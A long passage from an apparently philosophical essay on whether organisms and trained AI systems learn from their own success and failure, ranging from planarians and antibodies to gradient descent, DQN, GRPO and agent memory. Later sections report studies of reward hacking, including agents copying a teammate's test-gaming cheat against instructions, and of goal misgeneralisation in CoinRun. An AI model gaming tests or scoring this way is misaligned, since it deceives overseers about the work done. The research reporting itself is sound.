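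The two-headed worms are his best evidence, because changing an electrical pattern changed what the worms later regrew. Something in the worm besides its genes must store at least part of the body plan. It is harder to say whether the second head is a success or a failure, because that depends on what sets the standard. If the stored pattern does, the worm succeeds each time it regrows two heads, but if selection does, the worm is supposed to have one head and a tail, and it repeats the same mistake after every cut. Either way, the result of one regeneration doesn't lead the worm to do the next one differently.

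James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reject the broader claim that all organisms are agents, and argue that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. Pinet and colleagues cite evidence that the facial cartilage of normal tadpoles also becomes less varied before metamorphosis, so selection could have favoured a process that evens out ordinary irregularities. The same process could then correct an irregularity caused by thioridazine, even though no wild tadpole's ancestors had to cope with the drug. In Millikan's terms, the process would have a relational function, like the chameleon's, and the drug would be a new background.

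This is a good answer to the claim that new disturbances need an explanation beyond selection. But it doesn't show that the tadpole has no goal of its own, because selection could also have produced cells that pursue a goal. How a correcting mechanism originated and how it works are separate questions, as they were for the two finches with identical nervous systems.

### Selection inside one body

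Antibodies make it harder to distinguish the individual from the lineage, because populations of cells undergo selection within one animal. These are B cells, and each carries its own version of an antibody, a protein that binds to foreign molecules. According to the theory of clonal selection, as Bauer describes it, a human body makes about a hundred million different antibodies at random, enough for some to fit almost any invader. When an antibody fits, the cell that carries it divides repeatedly. So a body can recognise a virus that no human has met before, without representing the virus or learning anything beforehand. Bauer counts this as a preset response.

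That description omits a later step, in which the selected B cells' antibody genes mutate at a very high rate as the cells divide. Cells whose antibodies bind the invader more tightly get more of the signals they need to survive and divide, and the others tend to die. Immunologists call this affinity maturation. The procedure can be called "preset", but the resulting antibody may not have been among the original hundred million.

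In an invented case, one B cell in a hundred has a better antibody. In each round it leaves four descendants, which inherit the antibody, while each of the others leaves two. The better kind therefore doubles relative to the rest in every round. After seven rounds the ratio has gone from 1 to 99 to

2<sup>7</sup> : 99, or 128 : 99,

and about 56 per cent of the cells are of the better kind. No cell has improved its own antibody in response to failing. Among the cells, this is lineage-level correction.

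For the animal, this is individual-level correction. The same animal is infected, changes and survives, and some of the selected cells remain as memory cells that make its next response faster and stronger. Like Bauer's bear going on to the next log, an immunised animal carries the effects of one infection into the next. It seems right to say that the animal has corrected itself, although it did so through the deaths and births of its cells. But the animal isn't acting when it makes antibodies. So even a very adaptable process can respond to its own success and failure without being something the animal does to achieve a goal.

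The process can also go wrong in the way Natasha's learning did. In rheumatic fever, antibodies that bind well to streptococcus bacteria also bind to tissue in the patient's heart. Selection among the B cells correctly followed its feedback, which depended on binding to the bacteria, but the resulting antibodies harm the patient.

In the growing brain, connections between cells compete. A muscle fibre in a newborn mouse receives connections from several nerve cells, and within a few weeks all but one have withdrawn. The losing nerve cells usually survive and keep their connections to other fibres. So selection removes synapses, while the nerve cell and the mouse persist in altered form. Because synapses leave no descendants, Garson dropped the requirement of reproduction from his generalised account of functions.

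Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel showed in the 1960s that activity influences this kind of competition. When they kept one of a kitten's eyes shut during the first months of life, most cells in the visual part of the brain came to respond only to the other eye. When they closed both eyes, many cells still responded to each eye. Lack of use alone therefore didn't explain the first result. The closed eye had lost its connections largely because the other eye was active.

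This selection doesn't respond to how well the kitten sees. The closed eye was healthy, but when the experimenters reopened it, the kitten saw badly with it. The connections changed according to how active they were compared with their rivals, which is normally a good guide to which connections are useful. As a correction, this process targets something much narrower than sight. The outcome is a mistake only when judged by the history of selection or by the kitten's present need to see.

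### Conditioning in gene networks and cells

An embryo's cells could also learn without selection among them if experience changed their networks of genes that switch one another on and off. In *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, Surama Biswas and colleagues (2021) searched computer models of such networks from many organisms. They found several kinds of lasting change after a temporary stimulus, including a form of Pavlovian conditioning.

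A small invented network shows how this is possible. It has two inputs, A and B, and two genes. The memory gene M switches on when A and B are active together, and then stays on. The response gene R is on whenever A is active, or when B is active and M is on.

| What happens | A | B | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | off | on | off | off |
| A and B together | on | on | on | on |
| B alone again | off | on | on | on |

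B now produces the response that only A produced before, as the bell came to make the dog salivate. Only the state of M has changed, not the connections between the genes. But nothing in this network ever switches M off, so the network keeps its memory of the pairing and cannot register that the prediction has failed. R would still respond to B after B had occurred a thousand times without A, whereas a dog would eventually stop salivating at a bell that no longer came before food.

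The results of Biswas and colleagues come entirely from simulation and are predictions about living cells. Experiments on cells have studied other systems. Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, exposed amoebae to an electric field together with a peptide that attracts them. In the field alone, amoebae normally crawl towards the negative pole. After the pairing, many crawled towards the positive pole, where the peptide had been, and continued to do so for 44 minutes on average.

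In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (2024), Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues exposed human cells, including kidney-derived cells, to pulses of chemicals that activate pathways involved in memory. Four spaced pulses switched on a test gene more strongly, and for longer, than a single long pulse did. Spaced practice has a similar advantage in animals.

Both experiments show that a cell's past can alter its later responses. Neither varied whether a response succeeded, so they are closer to a dog learning to associate a bell with food than to a rat learning to press a lever for food. They make it more plausible that embryonic cells could learn, but they aren't evidence that a developing tadpole learns from a badly formed jaw.

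### Three tests

The easiest test is whether a system compensates for a disturbance. The injured zebrafish heart and many deformed tadpoles do. A feedback theorist can take compensation as sufficient for having a goal, and Levin takes it as a sign of mind. But it is weak evidence that the individual has learned, because an inherited mechanism would compensate just as well.

A test that requires compensation ancestors never needed seems stricter, but a disturbance can be new under one description and old under another. Thioridazine is new to tadpoles, although crooked cartilage is not. Similarly, a virus may be new even though the immune system's way of dealing with new viruses is ancient. Passing this test therefore counts against a simple selected-effect view, on which selection supplied a separate response for each kind of disturbance, but not against Millikan's version. Bauer thinks that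 passing can be evidence for represented goals if the range of conditions is too wide for any set of ready-made responses. Antibodies show that a system can handle a very wide range without needing a representation.

The test that best fits Bauer's view, with Ryle's condition added, is whether the same individual does better the second time. Pinet's and Jones's tadpoles went through only one round of treatment, so their recovery, or failure to recover, can't show this. An experimenter would have to deform the same tadpoles twice and compare them with others of the same age. The figures below are invented.

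| Earlier treatment | Days to recover from the later one |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Drug, and the face became deformed | 4 |
| Drug, but the experimenter prevented the deformity | 6 |

The untreated group shows that the improvement isn't just due to age. The last group distinguishes the effect of failing from the effect of exposure to the drug. If it also recovered in 4 days, the tadpoles would have become used to the drug and need not have learned anything from the deformity.

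Planarians come close to being a real case. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept worms in a barium chloride solution, which made their heads disintegrate. The worms then grew new heads that tolerated the barium. The improvement happened within individual worms, in response to a chemical their ancestors are unlikely to have met in such amounts. But blocking certain ion channels let the original heads survive and adapt, so the worms may have been responding to the barium rather than to the loss of their heads.

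None of these tests could satisfy Heyes and Dickinson. That would take something like an outcome devaluation test, and nobody has found a way to reduce the value a normal face has for a tadpole.

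## How training corrects an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine its output for any input. Training changes the weights so that the outputs score better by some measure. Researchers can record each change and the signal that caused it, which nobody can yet do for a tadpole or a rat. They can also train the same kind of network by individual-level or lineage-level correction and compare the results.

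### Moving one set of weights or keeping the best of many

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss, which measures how badly it is doing, is

(w − 3)².

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, finds the slope of the loss at the current weight and moves the weight a small step downhill. The slope here is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0, the slope is −6, and a step size of 0.1 moves w up to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step takes w to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, as a thermostat with a gain of 0.2 would. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and backpropagation computes the slope for all of them together.

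Evolutionary search starts with several versions of the network and doesn't adjust any of them. If four versions have weights of 0, 1, 2 and 5, their losses are 9, 4, 1 and 4. The search keeps only the version with a weight of 2 and makes four copies of it. The average loss falls from 4.5 to 1, although no version has changed. In Price's equation, this whole improvement is in the covariance term, whereas the improvement from gradient descent is in the change term. To get closer to 3, the search has to copy imperfectly. If the copies have weights of 1.8, 2, 2.3 and 2.6, it can keep the one with 2.6 and repeat the process.

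*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to networks with over four million weights. In each generation, about a thousand networks played an Atari video game with their weights fixed, and the highest scorers became the parents of the next generation. Losing a game did not change the network that lost, so correction happened only across the lineage. Across 13 games, the evolved networks did about as well as DQN, a system that learns from its own play, though they had five times as many frames of play. In Skiing and Venture, the search passed DQN's final score after one generation. As in Sober's classroom, it had mainly selected networks that were already good, in this case by chance.

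Evolution strategies fall between the two methods. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used them on similar games in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. The method scores slightly altered versions of one set of weights, then moves the original towards the alterations that did better. With w at 0, it might try −0.5 and 0.5. The losses are 12.25 and 6.25, so the loss falls by 6 over a distance of 1, giving a slope of −6. A step size of 0.1 again moves w to 0.6. The method discards both variants, even the better one, so Such and colleagues class evolution strategies with gradient descent, despite the name.

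It is hard to say whether these variants are a population. Salimans and colleagues spread them over as many as 1,440 processors. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with billions of weights using only 30 variants per step. In their program, a computer can alter its copy of the model, score it, restore the original weights and try the next variant. The first arrangement looks like a population of competitors and the second like one individual trying several things in turn, but both calculate the same kind of update. If only one of them counted as individual learning, whether a network was learning as an individual would depend on how many computers were available.

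An even simpler method makes a random change to a single network and keeps or undoes it with a probability that depends on how the change affected the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) showed that this matches a simple form of gradient descent as the size of the changes approaches zero. So one persisting network can improve by blind variation, as Campbell thought animals do, and still follow nearly the same path as a network that calculates the slope of the loss.

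Methods that succeed equally well can still change a network very differently. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles by evolution strategies and by a gradient-based method. The two versions solved 75.1 and 74.5 per cent of the test puzzles, but evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far. Most of that movement was a random walk in directions that hardly affected the task. Hoy and colleagues show that the squared distance of such a walk grows as

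α²dT/N,

where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of variants. Their settings were a step size of 0.00075, about four billion weights, 100 steps and 30 variants. The formula then gives a distance of about 87, which is almost exactly what they measured. Genetic drift is likewise stronger in small populations.

After training on four tasks in turn, the model trained by evolution strategies fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while the other model rose to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategies model improved and the other got slightly worse. Neither test was part of the training, so neither method was correcting for these results.

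### Why a classifier pursues nothing

How training changes the weights is separate from what feedback it uses. For example, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes using evolution strategies with up to about a million variants to teach a language model to predict text. Language models normally learn this by gradient descent. Butlin argues that the feedback determines whether a trained system has goals.

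His first example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained to sort 1.3 million images into 1,000 categories (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). This is supervised learning, in which the feedback includes the right answer. AlexNet receives an image and gives each category a probability. Gradient descent then adjusts its 60 million weights to make the correct category more probable.

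AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for agency. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, it learns to output "panda" when that pattern occurs, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Dretske's theory therefore implies that labelling a panda is an action. Butlin thinks this is wrong because AlexNet, like a heart, has a function but isn't pursuing anything.

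Butlin points out that in supervised learning the feedback specifies the correct output, so AlexNet doesn't have to find it by trial and error. He also notes that AlexNet's answer has no effect on which image comes next. In this second respect, AlexNet is like the dog that salivates at a bell, whose meal comes whatever it does.

DQN is closer to the rat with a lever. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on images of the screen and changes in the score. This is reinforcement learning, in which feedback indicates how well things are going but not what the right move would have been. A good move may also earn nothing until thousands of steps later. DQN therefore learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, it calculates the temporal-difference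 error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor for later reward, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in the new state, s′. Suppose DQN estimates a move's value at 2. The move earns no points but leads to a position where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7. Because the error is positive, training raises the estimate for the move, which later raises the estimates for moves that lead up to it. DQN therefore learns to choose moves that lead to later reward, even if they earn no points themselves.

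The 10 in this example is itself an estimate. If it is too high, training will raise the value of a move that leads nowhere. Suppose DQN then takes the action it valued at 10 and the game ends without another point. The error for that action is 0 − 10, or −10, and its estimate starts to fall. So a single correction may be based on DQN's own mistaken forecast, and real rewards correct the forecasts only over many moves.

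Butlin proposes that an agent is a system that selects some of its outputs in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. The system need not represent these connections explicitly. A system using Monte Carlo control, for example, only averages the total reward that has followed each act in each state.

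This definition excludes a robot programmed to run a particular maze, because the robot hasn't learned its useful moves. It also excludes a network that learns by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves, even if it plays exactly as DQN does, because its training corrected it for departing from DQN rather than for losing points. Butlin would still count DQN as an agent if engineers froze its weights, because its earlier learning would still explain its moves.

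Dennett's objection about the two finches applies here too, since DQN and its copy may make exactly the same moves. Butlin replies that it would be hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet using only what happens inside them now. But the two do differ now, because DQN calculates a number for each available move, which estimates future reward, and picks the move with the largest number. Butlin could answer that these numbers are estimates of reward only because of how training produced them, in which case the dispute is again about whether meaning depends on history.

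Butlin's definition also excludes programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choices available next time. Yet these programs correct themselves by their own successes and failures, as Bauer requires. A rat pressing a single lever for food is in nearly the same situation. The rat can also learn sequences of acts, but that ability isn't what makes its pressing sensitive to food. Butlin's definition requires an ability that DQN has and AlexNet lacks, but learning can be directed at an end without it.

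The evolved Atari players are harder to classify. They have the same design as DQN, and selection by total score favours moves that raise the score later. Butlin allows that the right kind of selection could create goals, but his definition of an agent requires learning. He also says that a system with goals stores information about how inputs relate to later feedback and uses it to change itself, whereas the evolutionary search keeps only whole networks and their scores. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* explains that such a search corrects a bad move very indirectly, by eliminating the policies that contain it, while other methods can learn after every action. With ten states and two possible actions in each, there are 1,024 complete policies, but a method that learns a value for each action in each state has only 20 values to learn.

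### Which end, and whose

DQN's training rewarded something slightly different from a high score. Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 so that they could use the same settings for different games. Hitting a 10-point target therefore counted as much in training as hitting a 100-point one. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a more serious example. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Like Natasha, the program would have followed its feedback correctly. But losing at chess doesn't leave it hungry, so its habit is a mistake only because its designers wanted it to win.

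The method of correction may affect how often a network learns to exploit its scoring. When Qiu and colleagues trained language models to give concise answers, models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the scoring unless a penalty was added, while those trained with evolution strategies did not. They suggest this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many slightly different versions of a model, so a trick that works only with one exact set of weights gains little. But Mnih and colleagues note that an earlier evolutionary system had found strategies that exploited design flaws in several Atari games.

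Whether the standard of success belongs to the learner depends on where one draws the boundary between the learner and its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything that an agent can't change at will as part of its environment. A rat's muscles are therefore outside the agent, and so is whatever computes the rat's rewards, even if it is in the rat's brain. The chapter adds that one can draw the boundary in different places for different purposes.

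If the learner is only the network, it doesn't correct itself, because a separate program, the optimiser, changes its weights. If the learner is the network together with its optimiser, its failures do lead it to change. For DQN, the learner would also have to include a store of past play, since DQN learns from random samples of its last million frames. Adding the scorer would put the standard of success inside the learner, though the engineers would still have chosen that standard.

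Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency always depends on choices like these, which they call arbitrary. An observer has to decide where a system ends, what counts as the source of its acts, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. For example, a fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

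The question "Does it learn?" has no answer until someone says what "it" is and what kind of change counts. Once those things are settled, whether a system's failures change its later behaviour is an ordinary causal question. Some ways of drawing the system's boundary are better than others for answering it. A rat's nerve cells and the chemistry that modifies them stay in the same body throughout its life. Engineers, however, commonly separate a network from its optimiser when training ends, so people then use only part of the system that learned.

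### Evolution or a lifetime of learning?

Training shapes a network before anyone uses it, much as selection shaped a chick's tendency to follow moving objects before the chick hatched. This comparison with evolution fits the evolved Atari players well but gradient descent less well, because gradient descent can improve a single set of weights without rivals, reproduction or death. The gradient determines the direction of each change, whereas mutations don't arise because they would be useful. DQN's training also explains why that particular network plays well instead of badly, but Sober denies that selection can explain such facts about individuals.

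Gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than selection across a lineage, since a single network persists and its own errors change it. But a rat has an evolved liking for food before it ever sees a lever, whereas a network like DQN starts with random weights, and engineers decide what counts as reward. A rat also has to act to learn what a lever does, while AlexNet learns from answers that someone else supplies.

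Butlin describes both selection and learning as processes in which something with certain features receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs, and feedback determines which features last. A feature doesn't gain a function just by lasting because of its effect, as with Kingsbury's rocks, so Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in treating natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate sources of functions. On this view, a trained network's features can have functions whether its training is more like selection or learning.

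### How language models learn

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. As with AlexNet, the feedback gives the right answer, and the model's prediction doesn't affect what comes next in the text. The right answer is whatever the writer wrote, even if it is false, so "Earth" is the correct prediction when a text says that the Sun goes round the Earth. Butlin concludes that models with only this training are not agents, however fluent they are. They are like the copy of DQN because much of the text comes from people who were pursuing goals, but the training corrects only departures from those people's words.

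Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. Some of it uses people's preferences, often through a second network trained to predict which answers people will like. In InstructGPT, an early example that Butlin mentions, the reward depended on how good people judged the answers to be. A false answer then counts as a success if it is convincing enough to win approval. Other training uses tasks that a program can check. Hoy's and Qiu's groups, for instance, used puzzles in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950.

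Hoy and colleagues describe group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as a standard part of this stage in 2026. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is from the group's average. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer is then 1.73 standard deviations above the average, and each wrong one is 0.58 below it. Gradient descent uses these figures to make the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so this comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

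The replicator equation also compares each payoff with an average. In GRPO, a model's answers compete with one another, as rolling and tearing do for Bauer's bear, but the result is a change in one set of weights. GRPO is therefore individual-level correction, provided the individual includes the optimiser, and it works by something like selection among the model's answers.

Such a model seems to meet Butlin's conditions for agency. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole answer, much as in Monte Carlo control. But one could treat the whole answer as a single act. The model would then be like the program choosing between slot machines, which Butlin excludes, because its answer doesn't affect the next question. Whether the model counts as an agent on Butlin's account therefore depends on whether each word or the whole answer is treated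 as an act. Treating the whole answer as one act is less natural if the task requires the model to run a program, read the result and decide what to do next, because its earlier outputs then affect what it receives from its environment.

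## Does a trained model learn from its own success and failure?

Developers usually stop changing a language model's weights before people use it. With the weights fixed, someone who gets a bad answer and asks the same question in a new conversation will get an answer drawn from the same probabilities. Training corrected the model many times, but that correction has ended, as it has for Bauer's man who lays his coat over puddles. S, the chance of repeating an act after success minus the chance of repeating it after failure, is therefore zero from one conversation to the next.

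A model can still learn when its weights are fixed, just as a rat can learn to press a lever without its genes changing. The model's input can fill up with a record of what it has tried and how each attempt went, and a change in behaviour caused by this record is in-context learning. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which Laskin and colleagues trained networks on a range of tasks and then froze their weights. The frozen networks still improved with practice on new tasks, even when the best choices were the opposite of those in training. Training by correction can therefore produce a system that keeps correcting itself after its weights are frozen. It is less clear whether ordinary language models do this.

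### Rewards in the input

Song and colleagues think a trained model does learn from its own success and failure. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. Before each new attempt, it received its earlier answers, a score from 0 to 3 for each step, and an instruction either to try something different or to build on its best answers. Over 50 attempts, it solved 90 per cent of the puzzles at least once. When it instead generated separate answers and any correct one counted, it solved 49 per cent. The model did worse when the researchers replaced every score with zero.

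That control is weaker than it looks, because a zero marks the model's good steps as bad rather than just withholding information. The scores also came from GPT-4.1 itself, so the model was responding to its own estimate of success. Better evidence comes from a task where a model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training ended. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while those of other methods soon levelled off. The model could not have learned these abstracts in training, so the scores probably did guide it.

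*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used stricter controls. A model wrote programs, with the share of tests passed as the reward, or carried out science tasks in a text-based world. In some runs it saw its earlier attempts with their true rewards. In others, the experimenters left the rewards out, replaced them with random ones, or reversed them so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst. The model did better with true rewards than with no record of its attempts, but it did almost as well when the rewards were reversed, random or missing.

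In a second experiment, six models each saw a fixed set of five earlier attempts at a programming task. Showing the attempts with their true rewards improved performance in 147 of 360 combinations of model and task. The true rewards beat both reversed and random rewards in only 14 of these, though ties counted against the true rewards.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often a model reproduced the best and worst of ten attempts it had seen. The table gives the percentage of its new programs that matched each.

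| | No attempts shown | Shown without rewards | Shown with true rewards | Shown with this attempt's reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attempt | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Best attempt | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The last two columns differ only in the reported result, so the difference between them gives a value for S. This is 0.030 − 0.016 = 0.014 for the best attempt and 0.030 − 0.025 = 0.005 for the worst. Both are positive, so the model responds to reported success. But seeing its worst attempt correctly labelled as a failure still made the model more than three times as likely to write the same program again. A Cross learner also becomes more likely to repeat an action after a poor payoff. Telling the model not to repeat its attempts barely reduced the copying.

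S could miss some learning here, because a model might respond to a failure by writing a better program, whether or not it repeats an old one. But the first two experiments measured how good the new attempts were, and they also found little effect of reward. The disagreement with Song and colleagues may come from differences in the models, tasks and instructions. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models, and Song and colleagues did not reverse the rewards. Some models may well learn from reward in context, but improvement over repeated attempts doesn't show that they do, because the attempts alone can produce it.

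### Stored memory and further training

A record in the input normally disappears when the conversation ends, so developers sometimes give a model an external memory. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether each task succeeded, writes down lessons and retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. On a set of online shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time without memory. Lessons from successes raised this to 46.5 per cent, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7 per cent.

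So failures seem to help. But the judge was right only about 73 per cent of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent gave similar results. A lesson may be good advice even if the judge misjudged the attempt it came from. Reversing every judgement would show how much the agent gains from correct judgements of success and failure.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents tend to follow stored examples that resemble the current task, even when those examples contain mistakes. With a fixed set of correct examples, one agent answered 16.9 per cent of questions about medical records correctly. Its accuracy fell to 13.0 per cent when it stored every answer it gave, and rose to 38.9 per cent when it stored only answers that matched the known correct answers.

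In all three cases, the language model followed examples, and only the filter distinguished success from failure. The model alone imitates, but an agent that includes the filter and the memory is corrected by its own results. This is close to Campbell's blind variation and selective retention, since the model produces the variants and the filter determines which are kept.

Storing lessons without selecting them well can make an agent perform worse. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Hippo* that a memory that only accumulated lessons helped at first but eventually left the agent doing worse than with no memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes one way errors can persist, in which a stored rule influences what an agent does and the next rule is then based on the record of what it did. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that many lessons agents write for themselves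 help with similar tasks but harm performance on others.

Some developers also train stored experience into the weights through periodic updates, as the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) explains. These updates resume the correction that ended when developers froze the model. But if developers trained the model to reproduce everything in its memory, they would reinforce the behavior that failed along with the behavior that succeeded.

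### Copying a cheat

An experiment on cheating shows how hard it is to separate the influence of success from the influence of example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Another company's model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time, even when the record showed an accepted cheat.

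Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed what the record said about it. Reporting that the cheat had failed reduced copying but did not stop it. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent of the time when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

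The agents may also have taken acceptance as permission to cheat rather than as evidence of success, which is the explanation Vaid favours. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without any example to copy. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had neither that sentence nor an example.

Vaid's other explanation is that the cheat gave agents a method. Agents could run the tests themselves, so they could see that even a rejected cheat passed. An agent that copied it might have been following the example or trying to pass the tests. Showing agents a rejected cheat that also failed the tests would help distinguish these possibilities.

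The results in the record were a teammate's, so the agents weren't learning from their own success and failure. This is closer to how Norway rats pick up food preferences from one another. Vaid did present an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. But the agent's own attempt was always marked as accepted, so the comparison can't show whether an agent would abandon its own cheat if it had been rejected.

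The effect lasted beyond one problem. When agents moved to a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, against 32 per cent of the others. Most of the first group had probably cheated on the first problem too, so their own success may have contributed. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. The weights were fixed throughout, so most of the change seems to have depended on the conversation.

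### The agent that ran past the coin

Even when success and failure have clearly shaped a system, it can be hard to tell what counted as success. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skill but uses it for something other than what training rewarded.

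In training, the programmers rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. But reaching the coin also meant reaching the end of the level, so the rewards would have been exactly the same if they had been given for reaching the end. Nobody could tell from the agent's successes and failures in training which of the two it had learned to pursue.

Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, and the more often they did so, the less often the trained agent ran past it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. So the training process responded to whether the agent got the coin. In the original experiment, the goal of training was to get the coin, but it produced an agent that headed for the end of the level.

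Function and goal also differ in Wright's plankton example. A selected-effect theorist can say that running right has the function of getting the coin, since training kept the behaviour for that reason, and that it fails when the coin moves. If sensitivity to success and failure is what counts, the trained agent can no longer learn towards either the coin or the end of the level. With its weights frozen, neither missing the coin nor failing to reach the end changes how it plays the next level.

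*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward. It went back for the coin where a standard agent got stuck. It can't have learned to do that from its own success and failure in the new levels, because it received no information there about when it had succeeded.

### Whether retraining counts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a game's controls are swapped, so that the left button moves the player right. A frozen agent that had learned to press "right" would keep pressing it, but an agent trained from the start with the swapped controls would press "left". The definition allows the change to come through retraining, so a frozen network can count as an agent because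 training in a different world would have given it a different policy.

Like Butlin's definition, this one separates DQN from AlexNet, but it doesn't distinguish learning from inheritance. In a different world, selection would also have given finches with a fixed habit a different habit, and rerunning selection seems as legitimate as rerunning training. Requiring the system to adapt with its present weights would exclude those finches, but also the frozen CoinRun agent. Language models would then qualify only to the extent that they adapt in context, and they did so only slightly in Kwon and colleagues' experiments.

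### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to measure how goal-directed a finished system is by comparing two ways its policy could have arisen. Someone might have picked the policy at random, or might have picked a reward at random and then found a policy that earns nearly as much of it as possible. If both origins are equally likely beforehand, and a classifier gives a policy a 0.8 probability of having come from a reward, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In small artificial worlds, policies with high scores tended to keep moving and to reach many different states.

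The trouble with judging goal-directedness by performance is that a system may fail because it lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

(R − R<sub>0</sub>) / (R<sub>c</sub> − R<sub>0</sub>),

where R is the model's average score, R<sub>0</sub> is the score from acting at random, and R<sub>c</sub> is the score it would get by using its abilities fully. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using unreliable measurements of their heights. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17, and its actual towers average 16.5, it scores 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

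Most of the models tested, which were current in early 2025, did not fully use their abilities. The models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. The ranking of the models was fairly similar across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a real difference between them. But the measure covers only goals stated in the prompt, and a system could score 1 without ever changing after a failure.

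In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behaviour with evidence from inside a model. Their agent moved through grids towards a marked square. It always succeeded in grids where it needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. Williams and Williams's pigeons were similarly drawn to a lit response key, even though pecking it lost them food.

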